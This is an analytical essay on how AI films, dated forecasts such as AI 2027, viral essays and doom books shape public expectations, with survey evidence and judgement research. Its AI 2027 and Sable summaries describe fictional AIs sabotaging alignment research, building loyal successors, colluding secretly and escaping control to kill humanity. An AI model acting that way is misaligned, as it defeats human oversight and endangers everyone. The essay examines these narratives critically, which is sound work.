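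Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether pictures, including some of film villains, affect support for AI. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some people also read a sentence about AI solving many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some neither. Independently of the text, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no picture, Siri and Alexa, two friendly real robots, or two film villains. The villains were Ultron, from the *Avengers* films, and a Terminator next to the logo of Skynet, the computer network that controls it. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

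The pictures alone made no significant difference, though a still picture lacks what makes a story absorbing. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the warning, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, at 2.50. The combination of text and picture had a small effect, with the interaction explaining only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence.

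These two experiments give some reason to doubt that people dismiss a warning because it reminds them of a film. Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to how much people opposed them. Pictures of villains such as the Terminator did not seem to weaken a warning about AI, since support for AI was lowest when the two appeared together. However, neither experiment asked people how seriously they took the danger, so Vicsek and Pinter could still be right about longer or stranger warnings.

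Surveys of what people watch have produced different results from Young and Carpenter's for fans. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* surveyed 287 people, 132 in person and 155 online. The more robot films they had seen, the more positive they were about robots, whether the films portrayed robots well or badly. Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, also found that people who consumed more science fiction were more supportive of AI.

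These results are the opposite of what should happen if frightening films simply made people frightened. Perhaps people who like technology choose to watch films about it, even frightening ones. They might also like robots in general but object to arming them, which would explain why the fans in Young and Carpenter's study seem different. Surveys like these cannot show whether watching the films changed anyone's attitude.

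### What *The Hunger Games* changed

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on political dystopian fiction, one with 272 adults recruited online and two with about 700 college-age people in total. In each experiment, one randomly chosen group read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a young woman fights back against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. A control group read and watched nothing.

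Participants then moved a slider to show how far various actions are justified against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The averages for the 550 people in the *Hunger Games* and control groups, across all three experiments, were:

| Action | No story | After *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damage to property | 28 | 34 |
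| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Brief exposure to the story made people slightly more accepting of violence, though most still disapproved of it, and did not change their support for peaceful disobedience. In the first experiment, a similar series, *Divergent*, raised the score for armed rebellion by ten points. In the second, Jones and Paris showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which are not about tyranny. They reported on Good Authority that these scenes did not significantly increase support for political violence, so the effect of the dystopias seems to depend on more than the violence.

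In the third experiment, Jones and Paris compared *The Hunger Games* with news reports and footage of anti-government protests in Thailand. People given the fictional story rated violent protest seven points higher than people given the news. They conclude that fiction can sometimes be more powerful than the news. But American students may have cared little about Thai politics, and a news report about their own government might have affected them more.

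The third experiment is also the weakest. The *Hunger Games* group rated armed rebellion only five points higher than people who had read and watched nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. The pooled results are more convincing, and the effect on armed rebellion would have passed a stricter test.

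Participants could change their minds about whether violence is right without expecting America to become anything like the country in *The Hunger Games*. Kitzinger could therefore be correct that audiences judge fiction critically, and Daniel and Musgrave correct that it affects them anyway, because a viewer may reject the plot as a forecast without questioning its moral. Similarly, a film about AI could change how people feel about regulating the technology, or about the companies that build it, without changing when they expect anything to happen. None of these experiments measured beliefs about the future of AI or how soon it would come.

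Jones and Paris also tested whether dystopian fiction makes people passive, as Jill Lepore claims. Across the three experiments, people who had read and watched *The Hunger Games* trusted politicians no less than the control group did, and were just as willing to sign petitions, volunteer or contact their representatives. In the third experiment, the researchers also measured efficacy, the belief that one can do something about a problem, and found no drop. Jones and Paris therefore reject the conventional wisdom that such stories reduce political trust and efficacy. Their results count against Lepore only for the first few minutes after people read and watch a short extract.

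PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes a much longer experiment in Italy, in which the psychologist Loris Vezzali and his colleagues randomly divided 89 high school students into two groups. One group read the *Hunger Games* books during the school year and met to discuss key passages. These students tended to become angrier about social inequality and more willing to act against it than those who neither read the books nor met. The discussions may have had as much effect as the books, since a year of talking about injustice could make teenagers angry about it whatever they had read.

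It is hard to know how far these results apply to dystopias about AI. *The Hunger Games* is about rebellion, and young people in Jones and Paris's focus groups said such stories made them feel that ordinary people could "challenge the status quo". *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* also have human rebels, so they might have a similar effect. That effect seems less likely with a story in which a superintelligence kills everyone before they notice anything is wrong, because the audience has no rebels to copy.

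## Essays and scenarios that put a date on disaster

A forecaster who writes a dated scenario wants readers to take the year seriously. *The Terminator* opens in the ruins of Los Angeles in 2029, but its makers were not predicting anything about that year. The forecaster also spells out each step leading to the outcome, so readers who disagree can look for a step that fails, and anyone can check the forecast once the year arrives.

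A dated scenario also makes it harder to think of the danger as far away. The Budapest students who placed a robot takeover 100 to 200 years away did not contradict any film they had seen, but their estimate conflicts with *AI 2027*, in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Readers who still think the danger is distant have to reject that date.

### How AI speeds up AI research in *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps the company's researchers build a better one sooner, and the better model speeds up their work even more.

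Kokotajlo and his co-authors express this help as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Progress on algorithms means finding training methods that get more ability out of the same computing power.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 |
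| January 2027 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best humans | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with a few humans still adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the multiplier, because AI in the story speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of computing power. The scenario estimates that each accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, so a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to five.

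*AI 2027* also includes obstacles to faster research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a person, yet its research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI. The programmers have to wait for the results of experiments, which need scarce computer chips, and each additional programmer contributes less than the one before.

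The plot therefore depends on AI's contribution growing faster than the obstacles do. Someone who expects the obstacles to grow faster can accept the story up to the end of 2026 and reject the rest. The authors themselves think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long.

The feedback may have begun, if METR is right that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. But a doubling of pace is far less than a 50-fold speed-up, and it does not show that the later steps will follow.

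### One vote, two endings

By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has goals that nobody intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It was also supposed to be trained to be honest, but on most subjects the company could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on how to control AI. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

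In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals. It then makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two countries agree to replace both systems with a single one, believing it will serve everybody. For a while, most diseases can be cured, poverty is gone, and people who warned of disaster are ridiculed. In mid-2030, the system kills almost everyone with biological weapons because it needs the land they live on.

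In the other ending of AI 2027, the committee slows down and humans stay in control. The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending came from looking for the most likely way to reach a better result from the same point. AI 2027 favors slowing down over racing but doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

Readers choose the story's ending by clicking on it, which suggests that the future is still open and should counter fatalism, the belief that the outcome does not depend on what people do. Within the story, however, a committee of ten people makes the decision. Public anger helps create the committee, but after that ordinary people have little to do except wait for the result.

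### Readers of *AI 2027*

Some influential people read the scenario. Its website carries a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, who wrote that nobody can know the future but this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, six weeks after the scenario was published. Later that month, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told Douthat that he had read it too.

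Douthat's opening questions included "When will Skynet be fully operational?" The forecaster he was introducing has little respect for films, but Douthat still used one as shorthand to tell his audience the topic, much as the Budapest students used *The Terminator*.

Not every reader believed the scenario. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called it "way off" and predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027. The scenario still prompted the blogger to make a dated forecast, which he published because he realised it would not count otherwise. Kokotajlo's group had asked for something similar, offering prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

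On the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that a vague forecast is more likely to be true because it rules out less. He thinks working through the details is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely. For example, the year in the scenario's title, 2027, was the authors' most likely single year for AGI but earlier than their median estimates.

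### Marking the forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland, 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated that, overall, reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The average conceals large differences:

- The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted rise.
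- They predicted that the leading company would have annual revenue of $18 billion. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- They expected a company to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth that much in October.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

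The total also depends on the averaging method. Lifland averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the version. Taking all fifteen predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. He preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which he thinks matters less than what the models can do.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario again in the summer. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses a figure of about 75%. Progress may have sped up a little, but the rise from 65% to 75% is poor evidence of that, because the group also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmarks. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over nearly all of a leading company's coding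 in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story.

The non-numerical predictions are harder to score. Lifland judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace, but admitted that one was easy because it was already true when the scenario came out. By the summer, some predictions had clearly failed. In the scenario, China's government merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but the group sees no sign of this.

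Their biggest error was overestimating how quickly the public would join the broad conversation their story was meant to start. They had expected AI to rise in a survey that ranks the problems people think are important, but it did not rise at all. They suspect that they chose a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

These marks are good evidence of how well AI 2027 anticipated the pace of AI in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about the disaster it describes. AI 2027 calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 far better grounded than the rest, because that part could mostly extend existing trends. Agent-4's disloyalty, the committee's vote and the attack of 2030 all come after 2026, and a forecaster could get every revenue figure right and still be wrong about all three events.

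### Something like February 2020

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published *Something Big Is Happening*, a 5,000-word essay about perceived pace, the speed at which people believe AI is improving. Shumer (2026) argues that most people judge AI by what they saw in 2023 and 2024, and that the gap between their impression and reality is "enormous and dangerous". The essay has no plot and predicts no uprising.

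Shumer asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and everyone else was planning trips. About three weeks later, offices and schools had closed. He thinks AI is now where the virus was that February, when a warning still seemed overblown. The comparison gives no date for the upheaval he expects, but it gives readers a strong sense of one because most of them remember how quickly that spring went wrong.

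Comparing AI to a virus shows well how a sensible person can miss something that is growing exponentially, but it is a worse guide to how quickly AI will change people's lives. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulations, purchasing departments and liability rules. A law firm, for example, can take two years to approve software that could already do its paperwork.

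Shumer cites METR's time horizons, but much of his evidence is personal. He tells an AI system what he wants built, goes away for hours and comes back to find it done better than he could have done it. Other programmers may recognise this experience, but it does not show what will happen to a nurse or an accountant. Data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that AI agents often fail at the tasks those companies' own staff give them. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) granted that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible.

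The essay had 20 million views on X within a day and 65 million shortly afterwards, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million.

People who repeated these figures often overstated them. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, which assumes that every view came from a different person. Pavón wrote that people had read the essay over 70 million times. In the podcast description for *Something Big Is Happening*, Lanos reported the views as 80 million downloads.

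A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. Some of those people scrolled past, some saw it several times, and some read it all and rejected it. The view count is good evidence that the essay got attention, at least briefly, but learning whether it changed anyone's beliefs about the speed of AI would take a survey experiment.

Even the readers whom Shumer convinced may have drawn a modest conclusion. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that working people should start using and experimenting with AI. Someone who followed this advice would buy a subscription and practise, which would prepare that person for the change but do nothing to slow or steer it.

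### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026, about two weeks after Shumer's essay. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Van Geelen was already the most popular finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, so many of his first readers managed money professionally. *The Ghost GDP Threat* reports that the piece was viewed more than 22 million times.

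The memo reads like an analyst's report of bad economic news. According to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), it opens with the news that American unemployment is 10.2%, 0.3 percentage points worse than expected, and that the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The small forecast error is a clever detail because it makes the figure look like real news to anyone who reads economic reports, which the phrase "mass unemployment" would not do.

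Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sets out the feedback loop at the centre of the story:

1. AI agents become able to do the work of programmers, financial advisers and middle managers.
2. Companies lay these people off to increase their profits.
3. They spend the savings on more AI.
4. The additional AI allows more lay-offs, which brings the companies back to the second step.

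Nothing in the story stops this. The unemployed spend less, even as companies produce more than ever. Van Geelen and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers. Well-paid people who had always been safe borrowers then default on their mortgages, in a $13 trillion market. Software companies default as well, because their customers can use AI to build the same programs themselves.

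The machines in this story work perfectly and remain under human control, unlike those in *AI 2027* and most films. A reader can therefore find the story frightening without believing that a computer could ever want anything.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. According to Lichtenberg, Flight began by pointing out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that the share of people using generative AI daily at work was "unexpectedly stable". These figures are evidence against Citrini's suggestion that software engineering jobs were already collapsing, but weaker evidence against the rest of the memo, since a crash in 2028 is compatible with a healthy job market in February 2026.

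Flight's argument about speed is stronger. AI might help to improve itself, but that would not make companies adopt it at an ever-increasing rate. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few new customers remain. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini describes would take vastly more computing power than companies now use. Competition for that power would raise its price, and once an hour of AI cost more than an hour of a person's time, firms would keep the person. That would slow the loop at its third step.

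He also argued that the money a company saves on wages still goes to someone who can spend it. If a company replaces an employee who costs $100,000 with AI that costs $40,000, it can use the other $60,000 to cut prices, pay shareholders, invest or pay tax. Total demand would collapse as it does in the memo only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent almost nothing. Flight pointed out that John Maynard Keynes expected rising productivity to produce a 15-hour working week by now, but people found new things to want and kept working.

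The best reply comes from economic history. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it with the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong, who had been sceptical of Citrini but thought more nuance could support its scenario. Total spending could hold up, as Flight says, while the people who lost their jobs did badly for decades. Some of the defaults in the memo could still happen, because dividends paid to shareholders would not help laid-off managers pay their mortgages.

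If Flight is right, the full collapse is unlikely, but office workers could still suffer serious harm. John Loeber also gives the memo's scenario a small chance of coming true. In *Contra Citrini7*, he calls the memo a compelling piece of "AI doomer fiction" and thinks people underestimate how slowly institutions change.

### What the fall in share prices shows

The memo appeared on a Sunday, and shares fell sharply the next day. Krugman thought the memo might have contributed, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it had "seemingly sparked" the volatility.

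Investors also had new tariffs to worry about that week. Brady (2026) reported on the Tuesday morning that European markets were dropping as President Trump's 10% tariffs took effect. Tariffs make imports more expensive, so they could easily have pulled down American shares too.

However, *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* describes sharp falls in the shares of software and payment companies in particular. Tariffs on goods should hurt manufacturers and shops more directly than software companies, while in the memo's scenario, software companies go bankrupt. The pattern suggests that fear of AI played a part, but it doesn't show that the memo created the fear, since investors already nervous about software might have been looking for a reason to sell. A better test would compare share prices in the minutes after trading opened for companies named in the memo and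 similar companies that were not.

Even if the memo caused some of the selling, the sellers may not have believed it. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers will choose. A trader who thinks the memo is absurd may sell in the morning because she expects less sceptical people to sell in the afternoon. If enough traders reason this way, the price falls even though none of them expects a crisis in 2028.

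Even a sincere reaction can come from a small change of mind. An investor might think shares would lose 38% of their value if the scenario came true. If the memo raises her estimate of its probability from 2% to 5%, shares should be worth about 1% less to her (3% of 38%), even though she still thinks there is a 95% chance it won't happen. A 1% fall in a market worth trillions of dollars would make headlines.

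Citrini Research joked in April that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, though "only *semi*-credible ones". Investors can react to a story within hours by selling, while most readers can't respond so directly. The episode shows that a scenario can move people who have an obvious action available, but it is little evidence of how scenarios affect everyone else.

### A book that gives no date

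*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by contrast, predicts an outcome without a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They claim to know that building superintelligence would kill everyone, but not when, much as someone can be sure that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict the path of any molecule.

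Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI system for useful behaviour can give it strange goals that its makers never chose, because companies train modern systems rather than design them piece by piece, and nobody fully understands what comes out. A superintelligence with such goals would use the Earth's matter and energy for purposes other than keeping people alive, and people would be unable to stop it. The first failure would kill everyone, so no one could learn from it. The two conclude that governments should agree to a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

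The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present it as one way things could go and do not expect the real events to resemble it. They seem to have thought that readers who accepted the argument would still want to see how a computer program could kill anybody, which is where many people stop taking the idea seriously.

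The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it, while New Scientist's reviewer rejected its conclusion. As with the essays, sales show that people were interested, but some buyers must have already agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. Because the book gives no date for disaster, they can't be proved wrong when a particular year passes without one. A reader can also accept every step of their argument and still decide that the problem won't arise until her grandchildren's time.

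### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Adam Becker reviewed the book for *The Atlantic* under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". The title hints at a common objection to all these works, which is that warnings of doom help the companies they are about. A product that might end the world must be extremely powerful, and investors may focus on that power rather than the danger. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related case in *The AI Con* (2025), that people who fear superintelligence and people who look forward to it are promoting the same exaggeration.

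Several bloggers said the same about Shumer. In *Something Big Is Being Sold*, Kumar checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but he thought that Shumer had removed context that would have made the claims less dramatic, and that the essay read like a pitch. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026) argues that industry insiders have a financial interest in exaggerating, and that the essay's urgent advice conveniently suits AI companies' business.

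One reply is that many of the authors have nothing to sell. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group says that the prospect of superintelligence is "not just hype" and that the group does not want to hype AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make the industry's main goal illegal, so they are unlikely to be advertising it.

This reply works for only some authors. Shumer's company sells an AI writing assistant. eFinancialCareers notes that Shah is chief executive of Littlebird, though most of its developers are in India, where he and van Geelen think engineering jobs are especially at risk. The AI Futures Project also has a tie to the industry through Jonas Vollmer, a team member whose venture capital firm invested early in Anthropic, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*.

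Another reply is that a motive does not settle whether a claim is true. A locksmith profits when people fear burglars, but anyone can check the crime figures to see whether burglaries are rising. Readers can likewise check the numbers in *AI 2027*. Motive matters more when readers have to take someone's word for it. They have only Shumer's word that he came back to his computer and found the work done, so it is reasonable to ask about his business interests.

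A completely sincere warning could still work as an advertisement, and neither reply addresses this. Kokotajlo told Sun that he worries about it. Testing for this effect would require evidence on whether investors or customers spent more on AI because a story about its dangers convinced them of its power. Critics of Shumer's essay infer the effect from who benefits, and the fall in software shares after the Citrini memo does not show whether the companies that build AI gained.

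## How one vivid story can crowd out other outcomes

Almost everyone dies in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, yet Eli Lifland, a co-author, told AXRP that he puts the chance of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) killing all humans below 50%. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they published. Lifland thinks that keeping people alive would take very few of such an AI's resources, so it might just move them out of the way. A reader who remembers only the ending could therefore become more certain of extinction than the people who wrote it.

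A story can show only one or two outcomes in detail, and research on judgement suggests that people will overestimate how likely those outcomes are.

### Detail and probability

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version of the test, 85% of students chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

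Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, they asked professional forecasters about possible events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. This group typically answered 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause.

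Suppose a story about AI has five steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story is still on track |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | 80% |
| The resulting systems have goals nobody intended | 64% |
| Their makers miss the signs | 51% |
| Governments come to depend on the systems | 41% |
| The systems turn against people | 33% |

If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has about a 33% chance of coming true. A reader who finds every step convincing may still finish about 80% sure of the whole story.

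Multiplying can also mislead people in the other direction. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. A 2% event sometimes happens, but Silver's method had a flaw, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should go up. Likewise, a company that misses the first signs of a disloyal AI will probably miss later ones too. The 80% figures in the table are supposed to allow for this, but people who make up such figures often forget to.

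### Events that come easily to mind

Tversky and Kahneman described a related habit, the availability heuristic, in 1973. People judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most said afterwards that it contained more women.

Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the winner it had imagined was more likely to win. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. People considered the event more likely after explaining it, even if they had known from the start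 that it was hypothetical. A disclaimer such as Citrini Research's "a scenario, not a prediction" may therefore not fully protect readers. But working out an explanation takes more effort than reading somebody else's, so the effect on readers may be weaker.

Events that are hard to imagine can seem less likely after people try to imagine them. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Students who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. People may likewise think a good future with AI is unlikely because they cannot picture one.

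The students interviewed in Budapest don't fit this pattern. They could picture machines ruling over burning cities much more easily than a good future, but they still thought that outcome improbable. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) offer a possible explanation. They found that people stopped relying on how easily something came to mind when they had another explanation for that ease. People who picture a robot uprising can trace the image to *The Terminator*. A forecast with footnotes and graphs doesn't give readers such an obvious reason to discount what they can picture, so it may distort their expectations more than a film does.

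Vividness alone seems to matter less than most people assume. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information is more persuasive than dull information.

### What a scenario can reveal

The Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was further from a sensible estimate. Forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations may not have thought of Poland, so their figure may have been too low.

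Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found a case in which detail improved people's estimates. One group estimated that 58% of Americans die of natural causes. When another group estimated heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. Listing the causes reminded people of deaths they had overlooked. A scenario about AI might likewise help someone who has never considered how an AI company could lose control of its system.

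Writing a scenario can also expose problems that someone can miss when just giving a probability, such as a 70% chance of a good outcome, because the writer has to work out how the world would get there. Lifland's group wanted a good ending for *AI 2027* that would still work if making AI safe required a pause longer than two or three months. He told AXRP that they struggled to write one that seemed realistic because they could not find believable geopolitics that allowed a longer pause.

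The most likely story can also have too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely development will never include it, though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more surprises, even though critics would have attacked them.

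The best defence of such a detailed story is that many routes can lead to the same outcome. A man is very unlikely to miss his flight because a lorry shed its load of oranges on a particular bridge, but he could also oversleep, forget his passport or queue too long at security, so missing the flight may be quite likely. In *AI 2027*, AI kills people with biological weapons because it has adopted goals such as gaining resources for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He regards the weapon as an illustration because he thinks misaligned AI that ran everything would have many ways to get rid of people, so showing that the weapon is implausible refutes very little of his argument.

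But anyone who uses this defence has to make a case for the other routes, since the combined probability of ten implausible stories can still be small. There may also be many routes to a tolerable future, most of them too dull for anyone to have written about.

### The futures that get left out

If people hear several detailed stories in which AI goes badly and none in which it goes well, the detail makes only the bad outcomes seem more likely. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) tested a remedy. People who explained why one outcome might happen became more confident in it, but the increase was smaller if they also explained a plausible alternative.

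Professional planners often write several scenarios at once. CFG, a European think tank, cites Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways in the UN climate panel's reports, among other examples. It contrasts these with Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which traces a single path. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Other people submitted alternative scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP these were less exciting than he had hoped.

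Even a story with two endings can encourage readers to sort the future into doom and success. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is better than extinction, but it is hardly a happy one. Alexander wrote that if AI is aligned, power goes by default to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the American executive branch, in a society one could fairly call "technofeudalism". People would live, and diseases might be cured, but almost no one would have a say in how the world is run.

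Slow harms are harder still to turn into a story. If companies hire slightly fewer graduates each year because of AI, the disaster doesn't happen on any particular day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future this way, without a machine ever seizing power. As companies and governments come to need people less as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they have less reason to serve people's interests. A film about this would have no villain or final battle, so audiences are much less likely to see such a film.

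In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of a mixed future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year despite the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo. Someone who reads both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* has at least one detailed alternative to catastrophe. But both scenarios come from the same small group and reflect its view that superintelligence is possible within a few years, so together they cover only part of the range of possible futures.

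### Three camps and their manifestos

Stories might also narrow the choices that governments consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps:

- **People worried about existential risk.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* warns that superintelligence will wipe out humanity, and calls for a global "off switch" that would let governments halt its development.
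- **Accelerationists**, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* claims that technology can solve every material problem, and treats regulation as an obstacle.
- **Critics of present harms.** The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) calls for research led by the communities that technology affects, and defends their right to refuse harmful systems.

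Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text presents its future as inevitable unless people adopt its camp's remedy. The first camp then considers little except central control, the second rejects regulation altogether, and some scholars in the third come to see reform as futile.

Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that none of the three texts discusses its rivals' remedies at length. But manifestos exist to promote a remedy, so a reading of three manifestos was likely to find this. Members of the same camps may consider many more options when they write policy papers or negotiate. Oldenburg and Papyshev also go too far in calling the institute's text "fatalistic", since the institute says that everything depends on whether governments stop in time.

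Oldenburg and Papyshev's evidence about policy is weaker. They point to laws and institutions that resemble the manifestos, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. They take the threshold as a sign that officials see AI's path as predictable, but officials might have chosen it simply because computing power is easy to measure. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, Britain's AI Security Institute studies both loss of control and present problems such as bias, so the camps' concerns seem to have broadened the agenda there. They also cite Onur Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, which found many conflicting visions of AI among people trying to influence the law.

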